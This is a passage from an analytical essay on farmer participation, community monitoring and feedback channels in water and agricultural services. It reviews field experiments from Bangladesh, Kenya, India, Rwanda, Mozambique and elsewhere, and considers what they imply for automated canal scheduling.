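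It needed many people, though, and they did not stay. *Water-User Organizations in Irrigation Water Management in the Gal Oya Left Bank* (Razaak and Perera, 1995) came from the institute that had set up the organisations, but it gives a much less positive account. It draws on a 1987 survey in which 100 field-channel groups assessed themselves. Nearly 90 per cent reported that more than half of their members received enough water for rice after the group was formed. But the organisations had peaked in 1983 and began to decline after 1984.

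Razaak and Perera give several reasons. Many organisers left for permanent jobs as teachers, and their less-trained replacements sometimes started over with existing groups. The officials who had supported the programme moved to other posts. Party politicians took an interest from 1984, which demoralised many farmers, and the money ran out in 1985. Some farmers admitted that they had joined mainly to impress the department and get their own channels repaired first. Few groups had much contact with groups on other channels. When the department introduced a computerised programme for issuing water, its engineers felt in complete control of the system and no longer expected much cooperation from farmers. This is the closest of these older cases to automated scheduling, and the software seems to have made officials less interested in the farmers, though it took away none of the farmers' formal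 rights.

Both accounts can be true. Groups that had gone quiet by 1987 may have revived ten years later because a whole season's rice was at stake and the committees where farmers could confront the department still existed.

### Duties without powers

Farmers who build a canal decide as they go who owns the water and who owes labour, and they can change rules that stop working. Farmers who take over a government canal are given the labour before the water rights are settled. Regmi describes officials who use the new associations to secure the community's cooperation but do little to help them govern. The engineers in charge prefer building to managing, and the farmers doubt that the transfer is serious and are unwilling to give it their time. In Regmi's view, people will put effort into organising only if they agree on what they must contribute and what they will gain, have secure rights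 to the benefits, and trust the authorities not to overrule them.

An association also controls very little if it runs only the lower channels. Razaak and Perera concluded from Gal Oya that groups on the field channels could work only if enough water reliably reached their outlet, which depended on the department. IWMI's reviewers similarly blamed the design of the reform across Asia more than its execution, because communities received responsibilities without adequate power or resources while the bureaucracy above them stayed the same. They proposed first reorganising the irrigation agencies to treat farmers as customers.

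Money is also a problem, most clearly in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Water User Associations*, Aarnoudse, Closas and Lefore describe what donors expect to happen. Better irrigation raises harvests, farmers earn more and pay their fees, the fees fund upkeep, and farmers who pay take part in decisions. In practice, this tends to fail early. Irrigated plots often bring in little and are only part of a family's living, so many farmers don't pay, and the association cannot afford repairs. Some people with their own pumps take water from the canal without joining. Membership favours those who own or manage plots, which leaves out many other water users, including women. Governments and donors have responded with new laws, bylaws, contracts and training, but Aarnoudse and colleagues found no evidence that national laws or bylaws improved fee collection, upkeep or the fairness of participation.

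Automation could repeat this pattern at a higher price, because sensors, software licences and gate motors cost money and few farmers can repair them. If an association had to pay for them while only the agency could change the schedule, it would be in the same position as the associations on most transferred canals, which pay the bills but don't control the gates.

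## Experiments on who decides and who monitors

In rural Bangladesh, Malgosia Madajewicz, Anna Tompsett and Ahasan Habib offered villages the same subsidised wells and randomly assigned who would decide where the wells went. This makes the effect of participation easier to isolate than in the Nepali canals, where farmer management was not randomly assigned, or in the 121 projects Isham and colleagues studied, which differed in many other ways. The wells supply drinking water rather than irrigation, but as with canals, whoever controls the outlet can keep the neighbours away from it.

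### Three ways to site a well

Most households in rural Bangladesh drink from tubewells, narrow pipes that draw up groundwater. International agencies promoted them in the 1970s and 1980s as safer than ponds and rivers. In the 1990s, people discovered that shallow groundwater in much of the delta contains arsenic. Wells that reach 700 or 800 feet down usually avoid it, but only wealthy families can afford one, so everyone else has to share.

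The project ran from 2008 to 2011 with a Bangladeshi charity, NGO Forum for Public Health. A village could have up to three safe wells if it raised about 15 per cent of the cost within 12 weeks. Staff gave every village the same technical advice and tested the water afterwards. Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett (2023), in *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?*, describe three procedures for making the decisions:

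- **Staff decided.** They typically spent two days mapping the village with its residents, then picked sites near households without safe water, on public land where possible. The sites were final.
- **The community decided as it liked.** Staff explained the offer and gave the village up to two weeks to answer. Residents later told focus groups that a few influential people, usually men, had made the decisions in closed meetings.
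- **The community decided under rules.** Staff first met poor and better-off men and women separately and told them of their right to take part. The village then had to decide at an open meeting that included women and the poor, with staff present, and everyone had to agree. If they could not, they met again.

Every village had to pay its share to get a well, so any village could refuse. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing a site among people who could already veto the whole project, and some did. In 16 villages where a layer of rock blocked drilling, the project instead offered treatment plants that filter out arsenic. *Community Participation in Decision-Making*, an early draft of the study by Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib (2014), reports that the villages accepted only five of the 32 plants the project could have installed. People said the plants took up too much space,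 needed too much work and were unreliable.

The sample began with 250 villages, half in Gopalganj, south-west of Dhaka, and half in Matlab, to the south-east. A lottery was supposed to leave 50 villages in each area without the project, for comparison. In Matlab, however, the project director at the time ignored the lottery and included every village in the south, where people had less safe water to begin with.

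This flaw affects the comparison with villages that got nothing, but not the comparison between the three procedures, because lots still decided which procedure each participating village followed. To estimate the project's effect, the researchers compared changes over time, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the project. That assumption looks reasonable. Use of safe water in the comparison villages fell by 4 percentage points in Gopalganj and rose by 2 in Matlab, and leaving out southern Matlab made little difference to the results.

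The study also lost data on 140 of nearly 9,800 households. Some of the people typing up the first survey had copied and pasted data for whole villages, and termites had eaten some of the paper originals by the time the researchers noticed. Rising costs and rock led to further exclusions, and the main analysis covers 107 villages with the project and 84 without.

### How a shared well becomes a private one

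The table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of households using safe water, as Habib and colleagues report it. The last two columns come from the 2014 draft.

| Who decided | Average rise | Gopalganj | Matlab | People who paid, per well | Villages with one payer per well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14 | 21 | 10 | 4.0 | 45% |
| Community, as it liked | 15 | 19 | 12 | 2.3 | 56% |
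| Community, under rules | 27 | 42 | 14 | 5.1 | 34% |

Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib published the main article on the experiment in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2021. Its abstract in the AEA RCT Registry gives the advantage over staff decisions as about 80 per cent, while the rounded averages above give slightly more than 90. The advantage appeared only where the procedure limited the influence of elites, and communities that decided in their own way did no better than the staff.

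The three procedures produced similar numbers of wells but differed in who could use them. Land that does not flood is scarce in these villages, and much of it is private. Better-off residents offered to pay the whole contribution for a well if it was built on their own land. Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib (2017), in a later draft of *Community Participation in Decision-Making*, add that residents believed paying gave them a right to the water, and that those who had not paid felt uncomfortable using the well. A well that one family paid for and had built on its own land could therefore meet every technical standard but serve hardly anyone, which is a form of elite capture that involves no theft or forged accounts.

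Staff knew that landowners might keep neighbours from using wells on private land, so they favoured public land. They put an average of 1.9 wells per village on public land, compared with 1.3 in villages where the community decided. But public land was often poorly located, so people had to walk further. Villagers had a better safeguard because they knew which landowners would let neighbours in. Staff could not easily find this out, because landowners who planned to restrict access had every reason to hide it.

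This is a very direct test of Hayek's argument. The staff were well-meaning and experienced, and they consulted people for two days in each village, but they still chose worse sites than the villagers did under rules. An AI system that surveys farmers and then computes a plan resembles the staff procedure more than either of the others. It could map houses and measure distances faster than the staff did, but it is doubtful that it could learn who breaks promises, though this is an inference about software from an experiment on wells.

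Requiring unanimity also produced unplanned bargains. Some people at the meetings stood to gain nothing from the new wells, but their agreement was still needed. Madajewicz and colleagues think these people asked for access to existing safe wells in return. Consistent with this, only the rule-bound procedure significantly increased safe-water use among people who did not use the new wells.

### When people bother to object

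The rules roughly doubled the project's effect in Gopalganj but added almost nothing in Matlab, even though the procedure was the same. Habib and colleagues use a small model to explain how this could happen.

One influential household lives at one end of a village and N ordinary households live at the other. Using a safe well is worth *a* to each household, walking to the far end costs *d*, and letting others use a well on one's own land costs *g*, with *a* larger than *d* and *d* larger than *g*. Take N = 9, *a* = 10, *d* = 4 and *g* = 1. If the influential household puts the well on its own land and locks the gate, it gets 10 and everyone else gets nothing. If a generous household at the other end hosts the well, the influential household gets 6, the host gets 9 and the remaining eight get 10 each, which makes

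(N + 1)*a* − *d* − *g* = 95.

A selfish influential household prefers the locked gate, and without rules it gets its way.

Under unanimity, any household can block that proposal, but a household that crosses a powerful neighbour loses V. Someone who thinks only of their own water will object if *a* is greater than V. If V is 6, they object and the well goes to the generous host. If the village's old wells are already fairly safe, so that a new one is worth only 5, nobody objects and the meeting unanimously approves the locked gate.

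The villages of Gopalganj did have less safe water at the start, which is consistent with this explanation. Habib and colleagues also used machine learning to look for traits that predicted where the rules would help. They compared the quarter of villages where the rules added most, relative to leaving the community alone, with the quarter where they added least. Beforehand, 20 per cent of households had been using safe water in the villages where the rules added most, compared with 65 per cent where they added least. Inequality and religious divisions, which many economists would have expected to matter, did not stand out as predictors.

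This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the average result. Each procedure covered only about 36 villages, and a formal test could not rule out that none of the measured traits mattered. The evidence for a contrast between the two areas is stronger, though a difference that large would still arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Gopalganj's villages were also larger, poorer and less cohesive than Matlab's. It is plausible that people object when enough is at stake, but these results do not establish it.

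The rules could fail. In the quarter of rule-bound villages that gained least, safe-water use rose by only 6 points, and 22 per cent of households said the decisions had favoured influential people. In the quarter that gained most, the figures were 50 points and 3 per cent. In Matlab, residents rated decisions made under both community procedures as less fair than those made by staff. Fieldworkers believed that much depended on whether a village had one person willing to stand up for the others, which a survey of average household traits would not measure.

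The meetings lasted about 90 minutes and drew an average of 33 households. Leaving the community alone instead would have saved at most one day of staff time per village. Even so, Habib and colleagues suggest reserving such procedures for problems that people find urgent. On a canal, that would probably mean the rule for sharing water in a drought. If an operator asked farmers to approve each week's timetable, most would soon stop coming, and the few who still came might well be the ones who needed monitoring.

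### Meetings and ballots

At an open meeting, people have to object in front of those they depend on, whereas a secret ballot lets them object privately. The experiment in Bangladeshi villages did not test secret ballots, but two other experiments compared votes with meetings.

In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken (2010) compared villages that chose local projects at meetings of representatives with villages that chose them by direct vote. In Afghanistan, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov compared villages that held secret-ballot referendums with villages that held consultation meetings. According to Madajewicz and colleagues, the Indonesian vote made people much more satisfied with the project and more willing to accept it as legitimate, but had little measurable effect on which projects were chosen. The Afghan experiment produced the same findings and also showed that broader participation reduced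 elites' influence over decisions.

The vote may not have changed which options won because the meetings had already been choosing roughly what most people wanted. Another possible reason is that the list of options stayed the same, since whoever draws up the list can largely determine the result before anyone votes. The same problem could arise with scheduling software. If a program generates three irrigation plans and farmers vote on them, they may be pleased with the vote even when all three plans serve farmers at the tail end of the canal equally badly. A high satisfaction score after such a vote would be weak evidence that the plans were good.

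A direct vote does not always weaken elites. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom (2014) compared direct and representative democracy in a historical setting and found direct democracy more open to elite capture. Some of the disagreement between studies may arise because "direct democracy" can mean either a secret ballot or a show of hands in front of one's landlord.

In another Indonesian experiment, Alatas and colleagues (2012) compared a central method of selecting poor households with two methods that involved the community. The communities were somewhat worse at identifying people below a fixed income line, partly because they had a different idea of poverty. The difference was too small to affect the project's results, and residents were more satisfied with the community selections. It is hard to say which method was more accurate, because the income line would also misclassify some households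 under the residents' definition of poverty. Comparing how well farmers and a program allocate water raises the same problem, since the result depends on whose measure of need is used.

### Paying villagers to keep watch

Communities that share a resource need someone to check what people take, as well as someone to make decisions. This monitoring is the fourth of Ostrom's design principles. The evidence for it came mostly from communities that had set up their own monitoring, and such communities may be unusually well organised. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated randomised trials in six countries that tested whether a charity or government could introduce monitoring from outside. In these trials, 400 communities received a monitoring programme and 347 did not.

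The details below come from Bhumi Purohit's brief of the same title for EGAP, the research network behind the trials.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with and without the programme | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 and 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water, in cities | Pollution | 80 and 80 | Pollutants in the water |
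| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 and 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 and 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 and 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 and 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

In most places the programme began with a community workshop. The organisers then trained selected residents as monitors and paid them to report monthly or quarterly for at least a year. The findings went to everyone else through leaflets, posters or meetings. In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter.

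Slough and colleagues pooled the six trials and found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised people's satisfaction and knowledge, each by a modest amount. The measure of "use" includes pollution and forest loss as well as water pumped, so the pooled result cannot be converted into litres saved. Effects were largest where overuse was worst, similar to the pattern in Gopalganj.

With monitoring, people became more willing to protect the resource in Liberia but less willing in Peru. Purohit reports that the researchers attributed the difference to each place's existing institutions. The threats also differed, since residents did the overcutting in Liberia and outsiders did it in Peru. Watching outsiders take trees without being able to stop them could be discouraging. This explanation is a guess, but canal users are often in a similar position, because a tail-end association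 can record exactly how much water head-end users take and still have no authority to limit it.

Farmers also need to monitor the people who run the system, which is harder. In an earlier Indonesian experiment on road building, Olken (2007) tested whether government audits or monitoring by villagers better reduced missing money. As Madajewicz and colleagues recount it, the audits worked better. Monitoring by villagers reduced missing money for labour but not for materials, and only when schools, rather than other village institutions, distributed the comment forms. Villagers presumably know whether they were paid for a day's work, but cannot see how much gravel lies under the road surface. Similarly, users of an automated canal can tell whether water arrived, but not whether someone changed the program's objective. If the comparison holds, they would need outside auditors for the software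 as well as their own monitors at the gates.

### Costa Rica and Brazil

The two groundwater trials come closest to irrigation, and their results diverged.

In rural Costa Rica, as is common in the countryside of poorer countries, elected residents run the organisations that supply water. They handle everything from bills to repairs, usually with little or no government support, according to EGAP's *Community Monitoring to Facilitate Climate Change Adaptation By Local Institutions*. Monitors reported to both these organisations and the residents. Bernedo Del Carpio, Alpizar and Ferraro (2021), in *Community-based monitoring to facilitate water management by local institutions in Costa Rica*, found modest reductions in pumping after one year and modest improvements in water quality and user satisfaction, and called for replications.

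The Brazilian trial took place in Ceará, in the dry north-east. Its design was the most modern of the six, with water-level sensors and monitors who were to report by text message. Few of the 80 communities took up the programme, and fewer kept it going. The trial found no effect on water use, which is unsurprising given the low uptake. If a quarter of the communities monitor their wells and each of those cuts its pumping by 8 per cent, average pumping falls by only 2 per cent, too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

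The researchers went back to find out why uptake was low. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) reports that communities were less likely to monitor where coordination was difficult, either among the leaders or across the whole community. Physical obstacles at the wells also reduced uptake, as did having other water sources or a supply that varied little, which left less to learn from measuring it. Washington State University, which made the monitoring devices, describes the low uptake in *Researchers tap into how we might better manage water* (2021) as a lesson in how to set up such programmes. The team did not regard the trial as a failure. Purohit adds that uptake was also low because the organisations running the programme had a weaker local presence than in the other countries, and because the instruments did not work in every community.

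The programme in Costa Rica also included reports to a body that managed the resource, while the one in Brazil did not. Nobody tested whether this mattered, but volunteers, and perhaps even paid monitors, could easily tire of measuring a well if no one was responsible for acting on the measurements. The Brazilian case is a reason not to expect sensors alone to create oversight of automated irrigation. If sensors transmitted their own readings, no one would have to send a text message, but people would still need to be able to reach agreement and have a reason to look at the readings.

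### From a village well to a canal

Unanimity worked for the wells partly because a failure to agree left everyone, including the influential, without a new well. On an existing canal, a failure to agree leaves last year's rotation in place, which the head-end farmers may like. Suppose a canal serves seven farms near the intake and five at the far end, and a proposal would move one hour of water a week from each of the seven to the other five. A single head-end farmer could block it under unanimity, and it would lose seven to five under majority voting. Neither procedure helps the tail-end farmers, even if the meeting represents women and the poor well.

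It might help to attach the rule to something head-end farmers want and don't yet have. An agency about to pay for automated gates could copy the Bangladeshi arrangement and install none until all the farmers on the canal agree on how to share water during a shortage. Tail-end farmers would then have the same leverage over the new gates that tail-end farmers in Nepal had over the spring repairs to a mud dam. This is an extrapolation from wells, and it would fail if the head-end farmers didn't want the gates.

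It also depends on having money to withhold. Donors paid about 85 per cent of the cost of each well, and villages put up with rules about who attended meetings and how they made decisions to get that money. The monitors in the six countries were also paid. An irrigation agency that is only changing the settings of gates it already owns has less to offer, so farmers may be less willing to let outsiders dictate how they hold a meeting.

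Size is a harder obstacle. The median Bangladeshi village in the study had 170 households, and a few dozen people could represent it in one room. The 2014 draft found no detectable effect in villages of more than 500 households, but only eight such villages took part, and the project allowed at most three wells per village regardless of size. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett, 2019) examined size directly in another safe-water programme in Bangladesh. Effort per person fell in larger groups, but these groups were still somewhat more successful overall at installing safe water sources, so larger numbers need not prevent joint work. Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group, however, because each additional person at the meeting can say no. A unanimity rule may suit the 10 to 20 farmers on a field channel, but a main canal would need representatives, and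 some protection against those who favour their own channel.

A village chooses a well site once, but a canal needs a new schedule every week or season, and the same people meet to discuss it for decades. This could make objecting riskier, because families near the head of the canal can retaliate during the next dry spell, or easier, because families at the tail end can refuse to help with the next repair. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

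The experiments also had short follow-up periods. The last survey in Bangladesh took place at most about two years after a well went in, and the monitoring trials ran for 12 to 15 months. At Gal Oya, a two-year follow-up would have measured the farmers' organisations when they were at their best.

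## Experiments on complaint lines and scorecards

Meetings and paid monitors take up time that most farmers can't spare every week. A feedback channel takes less time. It is a standing way for users to report problems or judgements to whoever runs a service, such as a telephone number, a questionnaire or a notebook. Researchers have tested several of these channels among farmers in randomised trials, though mostly for fertiliser, training and cash payments rather than canal water.

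### Why useful complaints go unmade

Suppose four farmers have neighbouring plots and the lorry with their fertiliser is late. If any one of them complains, the lorry comes and serves all four. Timely fertiliser is worth 2 to each farmer, and complaining costs 3 in fares and lost work. A complaint would bring the group a total benefit of 8, but whoever made it would end up 1 worse off, so nobody complains. If a phone line cuts the cost to 1, the farmer who calls gains 1.

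Economists call such a complaint a public good, because the neighbours benefit whether or not they help. Making it easier to complain does not entirely solve the problem. Each farmer still gains 1 by calling but 2 if someone else calls, so all four may wait.

The company also has to decide which complaints to believe. Casaburi, Kremer and Ramrattan (2019), in *Crony Capitalism, Collective Action, and ICT*, built a model in which it cannot tell justified complaints from unjustified ones without paying for a check. Suppose managers neglect deliveries in one season out of five. Even in a good season some farmers complain, perhaps because they want extra fertiliser for another crop, and any number of complaints from 0 to 9 is equally likely. In a bad season, the farmers who went without make sure that the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is seven, the probability of neglect once complaints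 reach it is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45 per cent,

because three of the ten possible totals in a good season are also seven or more. With a threshold of eight it is 56 per cent. A company that checks only when neglect is more likely than not will therefore ignore seven complaints and investigate eight.

If eight complaints are needed to trigger a response and one farmer's silence leaves the total at seven, nothing happens, so each farmer calls as long as their own benefit outweighs the burden of calling. This argument assumes that farmers know how many others have already complained, which seems optimistic when they are scattered over many fields.

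### The sugar-cane hotline

Casaburi, Kremer and Ramrattan tested the idea at a large sugar company in western Kenya, which had contracts with about 80,000 small farmers. The company supplied fertiliser on credit and deducted the cost from what it paid for the cane. Urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, was due three to six months into the growing cycle. In the year before the experiment, it came late to 22.5 per cent of plots and never reached about 4.5 per cent. Plots that got none yielded 36 per cent less, though they may also have been worse in other ways.

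Farmers who wanted to complain had to travel to the company's offices, and they may have worried about looking like troublemakers. Relations were bad enough that some farmers burned their own cane to force the company to harvest it.

The hotline ran from late 2012 to mid-2014. The researchers randomly selected some of 1,089 fields, which are blocks of plots that the company serves together. Farmers in those fields who had registered a phone number could call during office hours, and operators called them about every two months to ask about problems. Complaints about fertiliser went to the zone manager and the team that supervised the delivery contractors. The complaints bypassed the field assistants and their supervisors, some of whom had reason to hide delays.

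About 13 per cent of the enrolled farmers made a complaint. The table shows what happened to deliveries for enrolled farmers and for neighbours in the same fields who had not registered a phone. Plots that never received urea also count as not receiving it on time.

| Plots | Outcome | Without hotline | Change with hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | Urea never arrived | 10.4% | −3.8 points |
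| Enrolled | Urea not on time | 39.3% | −8.5 points |
| Neighbours | Urea never arrived | 9.7% | −1.0 point (may be chance) |
| Neighbours | Urea not on time | 37.8% | −7.5 points |

Casaburi and colleagues write that undelivered fertiliser fell by 4 percentage points, or 54 per cent, but their table implies a fall of less than 40 per cent. They also put the fall in late deliveries at 8.8 points rather than 8.5, which is about 22 per cent either way. The study appears to have remained a preliminary draft since 2019, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

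Punctuality improved nearly as much for the neighbours as for the enrolled farmers. This is strong evidence that complaints were a public good here, probably because a lorry that comes for one plot usually serves most of the field.

The hotline might have improved deliveries to some fields at the expense of others. Casaburi and colleagues found no sign of this in 36 months of delivery records, although the sample was small and the comparison was not randomised. The company could also speed up some deliveries without making others late, because many plots were getting urea in the fourth or fifth month and could have waited a few weeks. It is unknown whether the hotline raised harvests. The estimates are consistent with no effect and with the gain expected from better deliveries.

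The researchers paid most of the experiment's costs, and the company did not expand the hotline afterward. Casaburi and colleagues suggest that senior managers changed jobs too often to benefit from the investment, and that some did not want to hurt the contractors' profits. They admit this is speculation, but they propose complaint services independent of the company because of it. An irrigation agency might likewise stop running a complaint line if the complaints embarrassed its staff.

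### Calling farmers instead of waiting

The Kenyan operators both answered and made calls, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Lines that only take incoming calls can receive very few. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* that India's subsidised food system drew only 8,292 registered complaints between 2012 and 2016. The system serves hundreds of millions of people, and an estimated 32 per cent of the food does not reach its intended recipients.

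They tested the opposite approach in the Indian state of Telangana. In May 2018 the state government began giving landowning farmers 4,000 rupees (about $55) an acre to buy seed and other supplies before the monsoon. Agricultural officers had to hand out cheques to 5.7 million farmers, at one meeting per village. The researchers randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers by video that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers, and that they and their superiors would see the results.

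In areas where officers did not expect calls, 69 per cent of farmers had cashed their cheques by the time the monsoon arrived. The share was 2.4 percentage points higher where officers expected calls. The share who ever cashed them rose by 1.3 points from 83 per cent, so 7.8 per cent fewer farmers got nothing. These changes are small, but the areas where officers expected calls had 1.3 million farmers, so 17,771 more people received their money. The calls cost $36,000 and brought farmers about $1 million extra, a cost of 3.6 cents for each additional dollar.

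Officers seem to have worked harder because they expected someone to check. The gap between the two groups of officers opened in May, too early for anyone's use of the feedback to have caused it. The call centre began ringing farmers three weeks after the first village meetings, and the reports went out only in July, when farmers had already cashed 95 per cent of the cheques they would ever cash.

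The call centre could not have rung farmers whose phone numbers were missing from the government's list, but these farmers gained about as much as those on it. The benefits lasted longer for smallholders than for large landowners, probably because wealthier farmers in areas without monitoring eventually tracked down their missing cheques, while poorer ones more often gave up.

The calls were accurate enough to prompt an officer to try harder, but not to justify dismissing an officer. Farmers' answers matched bank records in 88.6 per cent of cases. But when the researchers compared pairs of officers in the same district, the better performer according to the calls was not the better performer according to bank records in 31 per cent of pairs, mostly because there were too few calls per officer. The call centre also tried automated calls but stopped because they recorded too many answers wrongly.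 Speech software has improved so much since 2018 that this is weak evidence against automated calls now.

Telangana was a favourable setting because its administration was fairly capable and its government badly wanted the payments to succeed before an election. The experiment also covered only a single round. Over several seasons, officers might stop caring about the calls if they learned that a poor rating had no consequences.

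### Monitored, or merely heard?

In *Feedback Matters*, Jones and Kondylis (2016) tested whether feedback works by putting pressure on staff or by changing how users see the service. They randomly assigned two feedback tools among 180 of One Acre Fund's farmer groups in Rwanda. The non-profit supplies farmers with seed, fertiliser and other inputs on credit and runs 11 training sessions a year. Members pay a fee and interest, and they can leave.

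One tool was a scorecard. Every three months, a survey team asked members multiple-choice questions about three of the training sessions their field officer was supposed to have held. One Acre Fund could see which officer the answers concerned, but not which farmer or group had given them. The team told each group its combined results before the next round. The other was a logbook, kept in the community, in which farmers could comment on anything at any time. Reading these comments took staff time in 2013, but language models can now sort them cheaply.

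Only 24 groups had neither tool. By the following year, 21 of them had lost at least one member, and just two had gained a new member. Logbooks reduced the chance that anyone left by 29 percentage points, and scorecards reduced it by 44. They also raised the chance that a group gained a new member, by 26 and 28 points respectively. Logbook groups also lost about two fewer members each. Using both tools worked no better than using one.

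Staff may teach better just because they know that farmers are grading them. To test this, One Acre Fund told its field officers to expect scorecards in half of the groups that had them and half of the groups that did not.

| | Officers told to expect scorecards | Officers not told |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorecards used** | 48 groups | 48 groups |
| **No scorecards** | 42 groups | 42 groups |

Being asked seems to explain the results better than pressure on staff does. If pressure were the cause, a false announcement should help a group about as much as a real scorecard, but false announcements changed the chances of losing and gaining members by only 2 points each. Scorecards changed them by 44 and 28 points even when the officer had not been told about them.

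The design is clever, but the test was weak. Only 19 field officers took part, and each served about 12 groups, some with scorecards and some without. An officer worried about being checked may have tried harder with all of them, and a comparison between that officer's groups would not show it. Men in the falsely announced groups also attended about half a session more, although this could be chance. Jones and Kondylis acknowledge that their sample was too small to distinguish modest differences.

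Several differences may explain why the announcement mattered in Telangana and apparently not in Rwanda. In Telangana, a senior official delivered it, the officers' superiors would see the ratings, and handing over a cheque was within an officer's control. In Rwanda, One Acre Fund judged its field officers mainly on loan repayments and number of clients, and did not explicitly tie the scorecards to an officer's performance rating. The Telangana study was also large enough to detect a change of one or two points, which the Rwanda study, with 180 groups, could not have detected.

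What farmers valued about the tools is less clear. In 2016, Jones and Kondylis attributed the results to a "taste for respect". In the final version, *Does feedback matter?* (2018), they credited farmers' greater control over the quality and content of the service. The experiment did not measure respect or control separately. Farmers neither scored better on tests of what they had learned nor harvested noticeably more, so they may have stayed in a service that had not improved.

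Keeping members is valuable in itself to a water user association, because those who leave stop paying fees. But an operator could also use a logbook to keep people content without changing anything, which is close to what Arnstein called placation. Jones and Kondylis warn that feedback may backfire if the provider doesn't take it seriously.

### Satisfied customers who leave

The scorecards were almost useless as a measure of quality. Fewer than 3 per cent of farmers said they were unhappy with any particular session, yet groups with neither scorecards nor a complaint line started with about nine members and lost an average of more than four by the next year.

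A large part of the explanation is that farmers could rate only sessions they had attended. The scorecard therefore left out the people with the most to say about why the sessions were not worth attending. In the groups without feedback tools, just 38 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women told surveyors in mid-2013 that they had attended any training.

Other surveys also report high satisfaction. Jones and Kondylis cite an Ethiopian survey in which more than 90 per cent of farmers who had received advice were very satisfied, although only 8 per cent had adopted any new practice or input in two years. In Telangana, 93 per cent of those who answered the phone were satisfied with the payment scheme, so the researchers had little chance of detecting an improvement.

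A canal operator that surveyed its customers would probably get the same flattering answers. Tail-end farmers who had given up irrigating might no longer be on the customer list, and those who remained might call the service good because they expected little from it. The operator would learn more by asking whether water arrived on the promised day, and by finding people who had stopped ordering water and asking them why, than by asking customers for a mark out of five.

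### Telling farmers what their crops need

Feedback can also go from the people who measure a service to those who use it. The Mozambican trial, the only one of these experiments about irrigation, covered three small schemes in which springs feed canals or sprinklers. Local people read the water depth three times a day at fixed points, and engineers used the readings to work out how much water reached each plot.

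In most weeks, between 20 and 50 per cent of plots got less water than their crops needed, even though each scheme as a whole had enough every week. In *Monitoring Water for Conservation*, Christian, Kondylis and colleagues (2022) attribute this to a rule of thumb by which farmers used the same amount of water all season, based on what a crop needs at its most sensitive stage. Just after planting, the average user therefore received 5.9 millimetres a day more than recommended. On the average holding of 0.6 hectares within the schemes, that is about 35 cubic metres a day that someone with an older crop could have used.

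Here, measurements revealed a problem that a complaint line might have missed, because a farmer who is short of water cannot know that the scheme has enough.

After a year of measuring, an extension agent (a government farm adviser) visited every farmer. Half the farmers received a card showing how much water their crops need at each stage. The other half also saw how much water they had used in the same months of the previous year. Christian, Kondylis and colleagues (2024), in slides also called *Monitoring Water for Conservation*, report that the personal figures made no detectable difference, although they cost far more to produce.

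The share of plots short of water roughly halved after the visits. Every farmer got some kind of feedback, so this is only a before-and-after comparison, and other changes could account for part of the drop. *Water when it counts*, the earlier working paper by Christian, Kondylis and colleagues (2018), also found that reports of conflict over water almost disappeared, with the same limitation. The sample was also small, with 118 farmers according to the slides and 147 households according to the World Bank's *Building More or Managing Right*.

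The results suggest an irrigation agency might measure a few plots closely and give everyone the same advice. If that holds for automated schemes, sending each farmer a personal water report may add little. The method of delivery seemed to matter, since the World Bank summary calls text messages ineffective and recommends giving advice in person.

### Reporting a broken pump

Some of the clearest failures involve village water points. In Tanzania, the organisation Daraja's Maji Matone scheme invited villagers to report broken water points by text message. It aimed for 3,000 messages and received 53 during a six-month pilot. *Testing the Waters* (Welle, Williams and colleagues, 2015) compared it with seven other schemes, four of which also appear below.

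| Scheme | Reports | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | 53 in six months | 66% of reported problems fixed |
| M4W, Uganda | 1,561 in about three years | 24% of reports led to a recorded repair |
| Human Sensor Web, Zanzibar | 5 to 10 at first, later about 2 a week | No repairs planned at the outset |
| Maji Voice, urban Kenya | 4,000 a month | Share of cases closed rose from under 50% to over 90% |
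| Smart Handpumps, rural Kenya | Sent automatically from the pump handle | 98% of pumps working |

Most of this evidence comes from interviews with people who designed or managed the schemes. The comparison also mixes villages with towns, where phone signals are better and customers pay for piped water. It still allows a rough test of three features shared by the Kenyan hotline and the Telangana calls: reporting was easy for the user, a specific person or office with the power to act received the message or faced the results, and someone could check whether the fertiliser or the money had arrived.

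Low cost does not guarantee reports. In Zanzibar, people had a phone signal, could charge their phones and did not find messages too expensive, but hardly anyone sent one. Price was not the obstacle for Maji Matone either, but poor reception and a lack of charging points were. Development Gateway's *SEMA and Citizen-Generated Data*, on another Tanzanian scheme, found that people who could report for free did not report more regularly. Reminders may have helped more, because total reports fell by 5 to 7 per cent when the helpdesk that sent the reminders closed.

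In Angola, caretakers of water points were supposed to report three times a week, and those who reported regularly entered a monthly lottery for phone credit. Even so, a third of the 120 caretakers never reported in about a year and a half, according to GSMA's *Development Workshop in Angola Case Study* (2016). The main reason was that repairs took months or never happened. Some caretakers also thought the system was broken when they received no confirmation.

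The case of the four farmers shows why this would discourage people. A call that costs 1 is worth making if it reliably brings a benefit of 2. If only 24 per cent of reports lead to a repair, as in Uganda, the expected benefit falls to about 0.5, which is less than the call costs, so it again makes sense not to call.

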